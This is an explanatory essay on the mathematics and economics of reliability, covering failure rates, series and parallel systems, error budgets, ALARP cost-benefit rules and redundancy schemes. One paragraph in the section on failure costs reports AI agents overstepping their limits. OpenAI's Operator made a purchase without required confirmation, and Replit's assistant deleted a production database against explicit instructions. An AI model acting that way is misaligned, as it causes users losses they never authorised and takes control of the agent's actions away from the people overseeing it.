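# The costs of making people, machines and AI systems reliable

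## What reliability is and how it is measured

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require of it, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. The system can be a light bulb, a bank's payment software, a nurse measuring out a dose, or an AI agent, meaning an AI system (now usually a language model with access to tools) that carries out a task over many steps. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter in a statistics handbook from the US standards institute NIST, traces the mathematics of reliability to nineteenth-century companies that insured ships and lives and had to work out which premiums would be profitable. Engineers later applied the same mathematics to machines, and then to software. Where failure would have serious consequences, engineers and their organisations make systems more reliable by adding spare parts, checks, tests, proofs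 and procedures, or by requiring the system to do less.

### Reliability, robustness and safety

The words "under stated conditions" limit what counts as a failure. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson describes a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The driver needed more stopping power than the brakes had, but the brakes did not fail, because they met their specification (the statement of what a system must do, and in which conditions). Reliability is also measured over time. NIST distinguishes quality, the share of units that meet their specification at the start of use, from reliability, which concerns how many still meet it a month or a year later.

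Definitions of failure differ. Leveson holds that a component that meets its written requirements has not failed, even if the requirements were wrong. Her example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a burst of spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The software treated the signals as proof of touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early, so the lander crashed. By Leveson's definition, neither the legs nor the software failed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) also counts it as a failure when a service matches its specification but the specification describes the intended function badly, which would include the lander's software. The choice of definition affects any published reliability figure, because a figure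 measured against a written specification leaves out failures caused by errors in the specification.

Robustness is how well a system keeps working when conditions differ from those its designers planned for or tested. A watch can keep perfect time on its owner's wrist for five years and stop the first time she goes swimming. It was reliable in the conditions it was sold for but not robust to water. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that handles "I want to cancel my subscription" every time but has trouble with "please end my plan". Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift when the situations a system meets in use differ systematically from those in its tests. Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness as one part of reliability, alongside consistency, predictability and safety.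 In the older engineering sense, reliability is a single probability, and the arithmetic below is based on that narrower sense.

Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. In a later column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Leveson compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing the same gun in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it is far more dangerous in the mall. A system can also be safe but unreliable. A lift that halts at every odd sensor reading is safe, but its passengers would call it unreliable. Designers sometimes have to trade safety against reliability. For example, a stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse.

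### Rates, mean times and nines

Reliability, written R(t), is the probability that a unit is still working after time t. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour, per use or per step. For parts that nobody repairs, the rate covers only those still working. If 1,000 pumps are running at the start of a 720-hour month and 10 fail, the rate that month is about 10 / (1,000 × 720), or 14 failures per million pump-hours. The mean time to failure is the average life of a unit.

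Systems that people repair need another measure, availability, which is the share of time a system is working. In the long run, it equals the mean time to failure divided by the sum of the mean time to failure and the mean time to repair. A system can be highly available and still very unreliable. For example, a service that drops out for one second every hour is available 99.97% of the time, but it cannot get through a ten-hour job without an interruption.

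People state availability and other success rates in nines. Three nines is 99.9%, and five nines is 99.999%. Google's *Availability Table* converts these percentages into outage time, and the last column here applies them to a count of operations.

| Level | Outage allowed per year | Outage allowed per day | Failures per million operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.65 days | 14.4 minutes | 10,000 |
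| 99.9% | 8.76 hours | 1.44 minutes | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 52.6 minutes | 8.64 seconds | 100 |
| 99.999% | 5.26 minutes | 0.87 seconds | 10 |

Each extra nine in a reliability figure, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, cuts failures to a tenth. Google prefers to count failed operations rather than downtime when a service can be partly down, with some copies working and others not. It also prefers this when traffic varies over the day, because a one-minute outage at noon affects more users than one at four in the morning.

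High reliability requirements are easy to write into a contract. The original requirements for the Advanced Automation System, a planned replacement for America's ageing air traffic control computers, limited complete outages to 3 seconds a year, or about seven nines. Avižienis and colleagues cite this limit as an example of an unjustifiably high requirement. A new contract in 1994 relaxed it to 5 minutes a year, or five nines, but the project still failed, wasting $1.5 billion.

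### When every step must succeed

Suppose a job has two steps and needs both. If the first succeeds with probability p, and the second succeeds with probability p whatever happened in the first, then the first works in a fraction p of attempts and the second works in a fraction p of those, which leaves p × p. A third step multiplies by p again. For n steps:

P(whole job succeeds) = pⁿ

The same rule applies to a machine that needs all its parts to work. If the parts differ in reliability, the machine's reliability is the product of their separate reliabilities. At 99% per step, a 100-step job succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The probability of success falls below 50% at the 69th step.

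| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The values in the table repeat along its diagonals because a job with ten times as many steps needs one more nine of reliability per step to have the same chance of success. To finish 100 steps with 99% probability, each step needs to be roughly 99.99% reliable. Online services face the same problem when they rely on other services, which is the subject of *The Calculus of Service Availability* in Communications of the ACM. If a website needs five outside services, each up 99.99% of the time and failing independently, it can be up at most about 99.95% of the time, however good its own code is.

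The rule assumes that nobody catches and repairs a failed step, and that failures are independent, meaning that one step's failure doesn't change the chance of another's. Both assumptions are often false. Dependence can make the true success rate much higher or lower than pⁿ. If 100 steps each succeed 99% of the time but always fail together, the whole job succeeds 99% of the time. If instead exactly one step fails in every attempt, and it is equally likely to be any of the 100, each step still succeeds 99% of the time but the job never does. In practice failures tend to cluster, and when they do, pⁿ underestimates how often long jobs succeed.

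### The constant failure rate

Continuous operation is the series rule with very many very short steps. Let λ be the failure rate per hour, cut t hours into n slices, and give each slice a failure probability of λt/n. The system survives all of them with probability (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, and as the slices shrink this approaches

R(t) = e^(−λt)

If units fail at a constant rate λ, their mean time to failure is 1/λ. A unit's chance of lasting that long is e⁻¹, or about 37%, so nearly two thirds of units fail before the mean time. A task of 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, has about the same chance of being completed without a failure, because a small, constant risk compounds in both cases.

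The mean time also misleads people in a worse way, because they can mistake it for how long a single device will last. A disk drive with a failure rate of 2 per million hours has a mean time to failure of 500,000 hours, or 57 years. That figure describes a population of drives during the main part of their service life. If 1,000 of them run for a year, about 17 will fail.

Under this formula, a unit that has run for ten years has the same chance of surviving the next hour as a new one. For many products, that is true only in the middle of their lives. According to NIST, plots of failure rate against age tend to be shaped like a bathtub. The rate starts high and falls over the first weeks or months as defective units drop out, stays level for most of the useful life, then rises as materials wear out. The exponential formula fits the level stretch. Because the failure rate is high at first,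 it is worth running new units for a while and discarding those that fail. Replacing parts before they fail makes sense once they begin to wear out, but would waste money if the failure rate were truly constant.

NIST works through a fuel pump that wears. Its survival follows a Weibull distribution, which generalises the exponential by adding a shape parameter:

R(t) = e^(−(t/α)^γ)

Here α is a characteristic life and γ is the shape. The failure rate is constant when γ = 1, falls with age when γ is below 1, and rises with age when γ is above 1. The pump has γ = 1.5 and α = 8,000 hours, so about 30% of pumps used 800 hours a year fail within five years. A constant-rate model with the same average life (about 7,200 hours) would predict that 10.5% fail in the first year, compared with 3.1% on the Weibull curve. A manufacturer using the constant-rate model would budget for more than three times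 as many first-year warranty claims as it would receive.

The constant rate stayed popular anyway because it describes a part's reliability with one number. *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015) traces the US military's handbook for predicting electronic failures through its editions. The 1965 version gave every single-chip integrated circuit the same constant rate, 0.4 failures per million hours. Later models were more elaborate, but when the handbook's users extrapolated one of them from 4K memory chips to 64K chips, it predicted 13 seconds between failures. That error came more from the extrapolation than from the exponential model, but a prediction from e^(−λt) can still be no more accurate than the data used to estimate λ.

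### Worn parts and design faults

Everything so far applies to parts like bearings and capacitors, which start out sound and fail at random times. Software is different. Butler and Finelli write in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that its faults are present from the start and remain for the system's whole life, so in one sense a program is simply correct or incorrect, and the concept of reliability does not apply to it.

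Chance comes back in through the inputs. A design fault lies dormant until an input activates it, and the outside world supplies inputs in an order that nobody controls. Say the program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p. By the series rule, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

This is the constant-rate model again, with λ = Kp. A flight-control program that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 36,000 inputs an hour (K). If it mishandles one input in a million (p = 10⁻⁶), it has a 30% chance of failing at least once in a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli calculate that p would have to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ to reduce that chance to one in a billion.

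The formula is the same as for a worn part, but here λ depends on both the program and the inputs it receives, so it can change even when nobody has touched the code. Leveson's column mentions the Ariane 4 rocket's navigation software, which was safe in that launcher but led to an explosion and a lost satellite when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5. The value p may not be constant either, because successive inputs resemble one another. For example, an aircraft in an unusual attitude sends the computer hundreds of unusual readings in a row.

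Worn parts and design faults also need different repairs. Replacing a worn pump with a new one of the same model restores the machine, but reinstalling a faulty program leaves the fault in place. Correcting the program removes the fault permanently from every copy that gets the update. Hardware can have design faults too. Microprocessors ship with them, and their makers list them in documents called errata. Design faults do not always look systematic from outside. Avižienis and colleagues note that most of those left in large programs are triggered only by rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, and engineers can find them very hard to reproduce.

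AI agents add a source of randomness inside the system itself. A language model commonly picks each next word by a weighted random draw, so an agent can succeed at a task and then fail at the same task on the next try.

### What a failure costs

Three things set the cost of failure: how often it happens, how bad it is, and whether anyone can notice it and undo it. Let q be the probability of failure per use, L the loss if the failure goes through, d the probability that somebody catches it in time, and r the cost of putting it right. The expected cost per use is then

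q × [d × r + (1 − d) × L]

Suppose a system fails in 1% of uses, an uncaught failure costs $1,000, and a caught one costs $5 to repair. Without checking, failures cost an average of $10 per use. Making the system ten times as reliable cuts this to $1. Catching nine in ten failures instead cuts it to about $1.05, which is nearly the same saving but may be much cheaper or much more expensive to achieve. The formula leaves out the cost of checking. It also leaves out false alarms, which Avižienis and colleagues list as one of the two ways a detector can go wrong.

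An average like this works for losses that a business can absorb many times over, but it works badly for the failures that Avižienis and colleagues call catastrophic, whose harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of correct service. Rabanser and colleagues report that safety-critical industries therefore judge the probability and consequences of failure separately. A part that rarely fails but kills people when it does may be less acceptable than one that often fails harmlessly. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

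The same paper collects failures by AI systems that differ widely in how much harm they do and how easy they are to notice. A newspaper columnist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought groceries for $31.43 without getting the confirmation it was supposed to get first. The loss was small and showed up on a bank statement. In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted an entire production database against explicit instructions, which was much more harmful and also hard to overlook. New York City's chatbot for businesses gave illegal advice, and it gave differing wrong answers to ten journalists who asked it the same question, so a shopkeeper who asked only once would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

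## How much reliability to buy

A buyer has to weigh the expected cost of failure against the cost of making failures rarer. Much of the second cost never appears on an invoice.

### Why a commitment costs more

A baker who works when she feels like it, with whatever fruit is cheap that morning, can make very good cakes at a low average cost. If she promises a wedding cake for noon on Saturday, she has to pay Saturday's price for the fruit, check the oven the day before and keep ingredients for a second attempt. She may also turn down a more interesting design because it might collapse. The wedding cake may be no better than the ones she makes for fun, but it costs more because the customer is also buying a promise. Firms pay for promises in the same way when their staff record and track their work, inspectors check it, and teams choose plain designs they are sure they can finish.

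This is one reason prototypes and hobby projects can look so productive compared with commercial work. A manager who compares a weekend prototype with a product that took a year is leaving out the value of the promise that the product will work reliably.

The burden of reliability grows with the size of an organisation. If each employee has a 0.1% chance per year of opening a malicious file that does serious damage, a firm of ten has about a 1% chance of such an incident each year, and a firm of 5,000 has a 99% chance. A rule that every new program needs approval would waste time in the small firm but may be sensible in the large one. People in large organisations also have to be predictable to many colleagues, and these organisations attract more lawsuits and attacks because they have more to take. However, a large firm can spread the cost of a security team over more work.

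Engineers who work on reducing risk are not building features that users can see, and Google's *Embracing Risk* counts this as a cost. The cost is hard to estimate, but many features turn out to be worth little. In slides titled *The Value of Reliability*, niallm cites Microsoft's experience that only about a third of ideas improved their target metrics. If that is typical, a repair that prevents a sizeable loss will often be worth more than the feature it delays.

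One objection is that regularity can save time and money. A choir that rehearses every Tuesday doesn't have to poll its members for a date, and its singers improve with practice. Manufacturers have a stronger version of this claim, "quality is free", which is also the title of a 1979 book by the quality manager Philip Crosby. He argued that preventing defects costs less than the scrap, repeated work and warranty claims they cause.

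The two views conflict less than they seem to. A factory can save a lot by fixing its process if it throws away a tenth of its output, but very little if it throws away a millionth. Similarly, nelhage accepts in *Efficiency trades off against resiliency* that some software changes improve both efficiency and resilience, but expects them to be rare in systems that engineers have already optimised well.

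### Slack as a substitute

Slack is time, money or capacity held in reserve to absorb a failure. A traveller who leaves two hours early can take a bus that often runs late. Computer services keep machines idle as slack. For a service to survive the loss of any one data centre, the others must have room for the lost centre's traffic. With two equal sites, each can run at 50% of capacity at most, while with ten, each can run at up to 90%.

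Google's Bigtable storage system gives a rough idea of what reliability costs. Services that answer users directly need clusters of machines with plenty of spare capacity, while teams that run large analyses in the background can use busier clusters with less redundancy. According to Google, the busier clusters may cost as little as 10–50% of what the others cost, even with identical hardware and software.

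Slack is cheaper to hold for many risks at once. Suppose a firm runs 100 projects, each with an independent 10% chance of failing, and each failure uses up one unit of reserve. If every project keeps its own reserve, the firm holds 100 units. If the projects share, the firm should expect 10 failures, with a standard deviation of 3, so 17 units will cover all of them about 99% of the time. For N projects that each fail with probability p, the shared reserve is roughly

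Np + z√(Np(1 − p))

where z is the number of standard deviations the firm wants to cover (about 2.3 for 99%). The term Np is the average number of failures, a regular expense that the firm can build into its prices. The other term is the cushion against a bad year, and it grows only with the square root of N. With 10,000 projects the firm would expect 1,000 failures and need a cushion of about 70. That is ten times the cushion for a hundred times as many projects. The common shorthand that N risks need about √N units of reserve is therefore true of the cushion but not of the whole reserve.

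Someone who takes a single risk doesn't get this discount and has to either hold the full unit or make the thing reliable. The discount also disappears when failures are not independent. If one recession can make all 100 projects fail, the firm needs all 100 units.

### Finding the best failure probability

Suppose a failure would cost $1 billion and has probability q of happening in a given year. The expected loss is $1 billion × q per year. The buyer wants the value of q that minimises the sum of this loss and the yearly cost of prevention. The best value depends on how fast the cost of prevention rises as q falls.

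Say each nine costs a fixed $1 million a year. Going from 90% to 99% reliability then costs $1 million and saves $90 million. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% costs the same $1 million but saves only $900,000, so it is not quite worth it. In general, if c is the price of a nine and E is the loss from a failure, the total is

c × log₁₀(1/q) + E × q

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = c / (E × ln 10), which is about 4 in 10,000 here. If the stakes rise tenfold, the best q falls to a tenth of its previous value, so the buyer buys one more nine. The expected loss at the best q therefore stays at about $434,000 a year however high the stakes are.

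Suppose instead that the cost of prevention is a/q, so that each nine costs ten times as much as the one before. The total is a/q + E × q, and the best q is √(a/E). If a is $1,000, then 99.9% reliability costs $1 million a year and is the best level for a $1 billion loss. If the loss is $10 billion, the best q falls only to about 1 in 3,200, and prevention costs and expected losses each rise from $1 million to about $3.2 million a year. With this cost curve, a dangerous plant still has larger expected losses than a less dangerous one, even when both choose the best level of prevention.

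| Yearly cost of prevention | Cost of each further nine | Best q | Best q if the stakes rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| c × log₁₀(1/q) | Same as the last | c / (2.3E) | Falls to 10% of its old value |
| a/q | 10 times the last | √(a/E) | Falls to 32% |
| a/q² | 100 times the last | ∛(2a/E) | Falls to 46% |

Either of the first two curves is plausible. Each added backup part that fails independently can cut failures by the same factor for the same price, which gives a fixed cost per nine. The cost of testing is closer to a/q, because it takes about a million trials to see a one-in-a-million failure once.

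Measured cost curves are hard to find. Google writes that one improvement in reliability "may cost 100x more than the previous increment". If every nine cost 100 times more than the one before, the costs would match the last row of the table. But Google publishes no data behind the figure, and "may" suggests a bad case rather than a rule.

The benefits are uncertain too. In Google's example, a service earns $1 million and every request is worth the same, so moving from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900. Moving from there to 99.999% would be worth another $90. Users may not notice that second improvement, because Google has measured typical error rates of 0.01% to 1% on users' internet connections. The $900 estimate could be too high or too low because, as niallm points out, customers often come back after an outage, some requests matter far more than others, and one long outage can do different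 damage from many short ones.

The estimate of the stakes can be rough. On the a/q curve, a buyer who overestimates the stakes fourfold will choose a q that is half the best one, and the total cost will be only 25% above the minimum. A hundredfold error, which is possible for rare disasters, would raise the total cost to about five times the minimum.

### When one mistake spoils the product

So far the value at stake, E, has been a given number. When a job needs every step to succeed, the value of making one step more reliable depends on all the others. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built an economic model on this fact. He took the name from the seals that malfunctioned in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If we leave out capital, the expected output of a process with n tasks is

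output = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

B is the output per worker when everybody performs perfectly, and each q is the average share of the product's value that remains after one worker does their task. The q's multiply, as reliabilities do in the series rule, so halving the q of two tasks cuts output by 75%. Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

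In a ten-task process, replacing a worker who is 95% reliable with one who is 99% reliable adds 3.7% of the product's full value if the other nine workers are all 99% reliable, but only 0.5% if they are all 80% reliable. The firm with the more reliable staff can therefore offer the new worker more. Kremer shows that in a competitive market workers of similar skill end up working together, and that small differences in skill produce large differences in pay. When work passes through several stages, the most reliable people do the last ones, because mistakes there would ruin a more valuable object. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and he painted the face and hands.

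Firms can also choose how many tasks to take on. In the model, the best number, n, satisfies −ln q = B′(n)/B(n), where B now depends on n because more complex products are worth more per task. Suppose, for example, that B grows with the square root of n and that a mistake ruins the product completely. Workers who are 99% reliable should then make a product with about 50 tasks, and workers who are 99.9% reliable should make one with about 500. Only 61% of the products come out right in both cases, because the firm uses the more reliable workers to make more complicated products. Other assumptions about B give other answers, but more reliable workers or parts won't necessarily lead to fewer failures overall.

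Kremer supports his model with broad patterns. For example, secretaries earn more at investment banks than at retail banks, and rich countries specialise in complicated products such as aircraft. He accepts that each pattern may have other causes. The model also has trouble explaining differences within countries. Collins's *O-ring and foolproof sectors* describes a revision by the economist Garett Jones, who wanted to explain why measured skill predicts economic performance across countries better than it predicts incomes within one.

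### Error budgets and deliberate outages

A company that doesn't know its cost curve can still set a target and adjust it. At Google, product managers choose how reliable a service should be over a quarter, and the failures this target permits are the service's error budget. If the target is for 99.999% of queries to succeed, the budget is 0.001%, and a fault that makes 0.0002% of the quarter's queries fail uses a fifth of it. Developers can release new features until the budget runs out, and then they pause releases to work on testing and resilience. Outages the developers did not cause, such as network failures, also count against the budget.

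Managers judge developers on speed and reliability engineers on uptime, and the budget settles the old conflict this causes. It also gives both groups a reason not to exceed the reliability target, because an unused budget means they could have taken more risk. Alvidrez (2015) lists faster releases and less spare capacity among the ways a team can use the budget, and advises choosing risks that are easy to reverse.

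But a count of failed requests is a crude measure of harm. Google's chapter compares a contacts program that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else. For the second fault, Google would consider shutting down the whole service while engineers fix it, even though the shutdown would use up far more of the error budget than the fault itself.

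A service can also be too reliable for its users' good. Chubby is Google's lock service, a program that lets many computers agree on which of them may use a shared resource. Its global version failed so rarely that engineers designed other services as if it never would. When it did fail, so did those services. Google's engineers then began taking it down on purpose in any quarter when real failures had not brought its availability down to the target. Google's *Service Level Objectives* explains that people build on the performance they get, whatever the provider has promised.

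*SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my* (Ross and Rensin, 2017) describes a second case at the company. Some servers meant only for testing had so little support that staff could wait 48 hours before looking at a fault. Teams came to depend on them anyway, and a few hours of downtime caused widespread alarm. The servers' owners now announce a planned outage every quarter, block all but a few approved services for several hours, and then list the teams that need to move elsewhere. The exercise reduces availability somewhat, but it exposes hidden dependencies while someone is ready to end the outage.

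### The valley of medium reliability

John D. Cook, in *The valley of medium reliability*, argues that a system can become more dangerous as it improves, because its users stop preparing for failure. Early GPS was so poor that drivers did not trust it blindly. Once it got a little better, they trusted it when they shouldn't have. He thinks the homeowners most at risk from floods are those whose land could flood but hasn't yet, because they don't buy insurance.

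Suppose a service fails one day in ten, and its users keep a backup, so each failure costs them $1. Their average loss is 10 cents a day. The service then improves to one failure in a hundred days, and the users drop the backup, so each failure costs them $50. Their average loss rises to 50 cents a day, although the service is ten times as reliable. At one failure in 10,000 days, still without a backup, the loss falls to half a cent a day. The earlier minimisation does not show this increase because it held the cost of a failure fixed while q changed.

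The users may still have been right to drop the backup, if keeping it cost more than 49 cents a day. They go wrong when they don't know how reliable the service is, or don't notice that they have come to depend on it. Cook gives examples but doesn't measure how common or how deep the valley is. He expects the problem to be worse with AI, because its failures become stranger as they become rarer, and people have designed their precautions around human mistakes.

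### As low as reasonably practicable

When failures kill people, deciding how much to spend on reliability requires putting a dollar value on preventing a death. Economists usually estimate this from what people would pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. This amount is called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

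British law requires employers to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, takes the meaning of this phrase from a 1949 court case, Edwards v. National Coal Board. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that an employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. An employer may therefore have to adopt a measure that costs twice as much as it saves, even though an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it.

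No formula determines how far the cost of reducing a risk can exceed the benefit before it is too high. As a starting point, the HSE division responsible for nuclear safety uses factors that the regulator gave to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public.

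HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Removing the risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283, using 2003 values of £1,336,800 per death and smaller sums for injuries. Multiplying by ten for gross disproportion raises this to about £93,000. The value placed on each death matters about as much as the multiplier. At the current American figure, the 20 deaths alone would contribute $71,000 before multiplication, compared with £6,684 in the British example.

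In the minimisation above, a factor of ten has the same effect as raising the stakes tenfold. It divides the best failure probability by ten if each extra nine costs the same, but only by about three if the cost rises as a/q.

### Where averages stop helping

The plant's £9,283 depends heavily on the estimate of 1 in 100,000. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the benefit is a hundred times larger. Explosions are too rare for anyone to check the estimate by observation. HSE asks companies to test how their conclusions change under other assumptions, and notes that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more.

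Analysts also choose how much to discount future costs and benefits, which means counting them for less the further away they are. At the British government's standard rate of 3.5%, £1 million of harm 30 years away counts as about £356,000. At its 1.5% rate for health, the same harm counts as about £640,000. The Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* reports that the Treasury's February 2026 guidance adds a test with lower rates for projects that last beyond 50 years. HSE is already cautious about discounting over such long periods.

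Average outcomes can obscure the risk of irreversible loss. Suppose a firm that skips a safeguard grows by 2% a year instead of standing still, but has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed. After a century, its average wealth is 2.7 times what it started with, counting destruction as zero, but there is a 63% chance that it no longer exists. An investor with shares in hundreds of such firms might accept those odds if the firms fail independently. People who live next to one of the firm's plants can't spread the risk of losing their town in the same way.

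Insurance pools losses so that each policyholder makes steady payments instead of bearing a large loss alone. It relies on the same square-root cushion as slack, and it fails when one event can hit most policyholders at once or when a single loss is bigger than the pool. A company can also ignore losses beyond what it could pay. If a failure would do $1 billion of damage, a company worth only $200 million has reason to accept a failure probability five times higher than if it had to cover all the damage, assuming each extra nine of reliability costs the same amount. HSE's checklist partly corrects this by requiring companies to count avoided harm to the public as a benefit of prevention.

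The price of a life applies only to small risks. A person who would pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death would not usually accept $14.2 million to die for certain. HSE does not allow a cost-benefit analysis to justify a risk it considers intolerable, however much removing the risk would cost.

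## Redundant parts and majority votes

Redundancy is a common way to make failures rarer. It means having more parts, copies or bits than a task needs, so that some can fail without the whole failing. The usual formulas assume that the copies fail independently, so they can be badly wrong when the copies share a power supply or a design fault.

### Spares

Suppose a cellar has a pump that fails in 10% of storms. If a second pump fails independently, both fail in 1% of storms, and a third pump reduces this to 0.1%. For n copies that each fail with probability q:

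P(all fail) = qⁿ

Engineers call this parallel redundancy. It can give the fixed price per nine described earlier, because each extra pump costs the same and adds one nine. If each pump failed in only 1% of storms, each extra one would add two nines.

This works because one pump is enough and a dead pump does no harm. Other parts can fail in more than one way. A valve can stick open or shut. Two valves on parallel pipes protect against one that sticks shut, because the water can take the other pipe, but they nearly double the chance that one sticks open and the flow can't be stopped. Two valves in a row on a single pipe have the opposite effect. Protecting against both faults takes four valves.

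Often one working unit is not enough. A system that needs any k of its n units works with probability

R = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where p is the reliability of one unit and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units from n. A pumping station that needs three pumps, each 99% reliable, works 97% of the time if it has exactly three. With a fourth pump it works 99.94% of the time, so a third more hardware cuts failures by a factor of 50. A fifth pump raises this to 99.999%. Giving each of the three pumps its own dedicated spare would take six pumps and reach only 99.97%, because a dedicated spare can't stand in for the other pumps.

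A spare can also wait switched off, which saves power and usually wear. If units fail at a constant rate λ while running and never while off, two units running side by side last 1.5/λ on average, and one unit followed by a standby spare lasts 2/λ. But something has to notice the failure and switch the spare on. If that works with probability c, the standby pair survives to time t with probability

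R(t) = e^(−λt) (1 + cλt)

Over a period one-tenth as long as a unit's mean life, the probability of survival is 90.5% for a single unit, 99.1% for two running units, and 99.5% for a standby pair with a perfect switch. If the switch works only 95% of the time, the standby pair is no more reliable than the two running units.

A NASA design guide on spaceborne computers mentions machines that held unpowered spares of every subsystem, including an experimental self-repairing computer at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The Skylab space station had one active computer and one on standby. Switching between them could take up to 2.75 seconds, according to Sklaroff's *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers*. That would have been too slow for the Space Shuttle, which had to recover from a computer failure in less than a second during launch and landing.

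### Two out of three

A broken pump is easy to notice, but a broken computer may keep sending wrong numbers. If two computers disagree, their users know that something is wrong but not which one to believe. In triple modular redundancy, three computers do the same calculation, and a device called a voter passes on whatever answer at least two of them give.

Let R be the reliability of one unit, and assume for now that the voter is perfect. All three units work with probability R³. There are three ways for exactly one to fail, each with probability R²(1 − R). The triple works in all these cases, so its reliability is

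R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³

At R = 0.99 this is 0.9997. For three times the hardware plus a voter, failures fall from 1% to 0.03%.

| One unit | Three units, majority vote | Three units, any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.784 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.999 |
| 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.999999 |

The gain disappears at R = 0.5, and below that voting is less reliable than a single unit. The last column shows how much better three units do when a failed unit is obvious and no vote is needed.

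With a constant failure rate, R is e^(−λt), so the triple's reliability is 3e^(−2λt) − 2e^(−3λt). Integrating this over time gives a mean life of 3/(2λ) − 2/(3λ) = 5/(6λ), only five sixths of a single unit's. The same answer follows without calculus. On average, the first of the three units fails after 1/(3λ) and the second fails 1/(2λ) later, which leaves no working majority.

If each unit has a mean life of 1,000 hours and none is repaired, the triple fails on 2.5% of 100-hour missions, compared with 9.5% for a single unit. The advantage is gone by 693 hours, when R has fallen to one half. On longer missions the triple is more likely to fail than a single unit. At 1,000 hours, the failure rates are 69% and 63%.

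If a crew replaces each failed unit in ten hours on average, the triple's mean life rises from 833 hours to 17,500. Three units need a repair every 333 hours on average, compared with every 1,000 for a single unit. The crew also has to learn of the first failure, which the vote masks. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) points out that a modified voter can report the disagreement, so that staff can replace the faulty unit while the machine runs.

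### Dividing the machine into modules

Lyons and Vanderkulk were designing for space and military uses where nobody could make repairs. A typical requirement was a computer with a 95% chance of running for perhaps 100 hours, about the average life of existing machines. Only 37% of single machines last that long, and tripling the whole machine slightly lowers the odds.

They proposed tripling small parts of the computer instead. If the computer consists of 60 equally reliable modules, each has a 98.3% chance of surviving the mission. Tripling each module and voting on its output raises the whole computer's chance of survival to about 95%, because two failures now matter only if they occur in the same trio.

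With perfect voters, dividing the computer into more modules would always make it more reliable. Lyons and Vanderkulk also worked through the case where each module's voting circuitry is 99.9% reliable. A design with 67 modules then takes 3.2 times the hardware of the plain computer and cuts the chance of failure from 63% to 5%. The most reliable design has about 1,000 modules and takes six times the hardware, because each module is no bigger than the circuitry that votes on its inputs, but it lowers the chance of failure only from 5% to 1.2%. Dividing the computer further makes it less reliable. They recommend redundancy as a supplement to reliable components and simple designs, because it adds most to a machine that is already reliable.

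### Von Neumann's bundles

A voter that is much simpler than the unit it checks can be much more reliable. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann asked what happens when every part, including the voters, errs equally often.

His machines consist of simple logic gates, which he called organs. Each gate gives the wrong output with probability ε every time it operates, independently of the others. Errors accumulate, so a one-bit memory that errs on average once in 200 cycles is right 68% of the time after 100 cycles and hardly better than a coin toss after 500. Voting can't eliminate these errors, because the last voter is also a gate and errs with probability ε. Claude Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, called this a "Who will watch the watchman" situation.

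Von Neumann first worked out how far voting could go anyway. If three copies of a signal are each wrong with probability η, the voter's output is wrong with probability

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The last bracket applies the formula for the triple to errors instead of successes. The other terms account for the voter's own mistakes. If ε is below 1/6, repeated voting holds the error slightly above ε. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error drifts towards one half and the output becomes meaningless.

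This scheme can't push the error below ε. The machine also roughly triples in size with each added layer of logic, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates, which von Neumann estimated was somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

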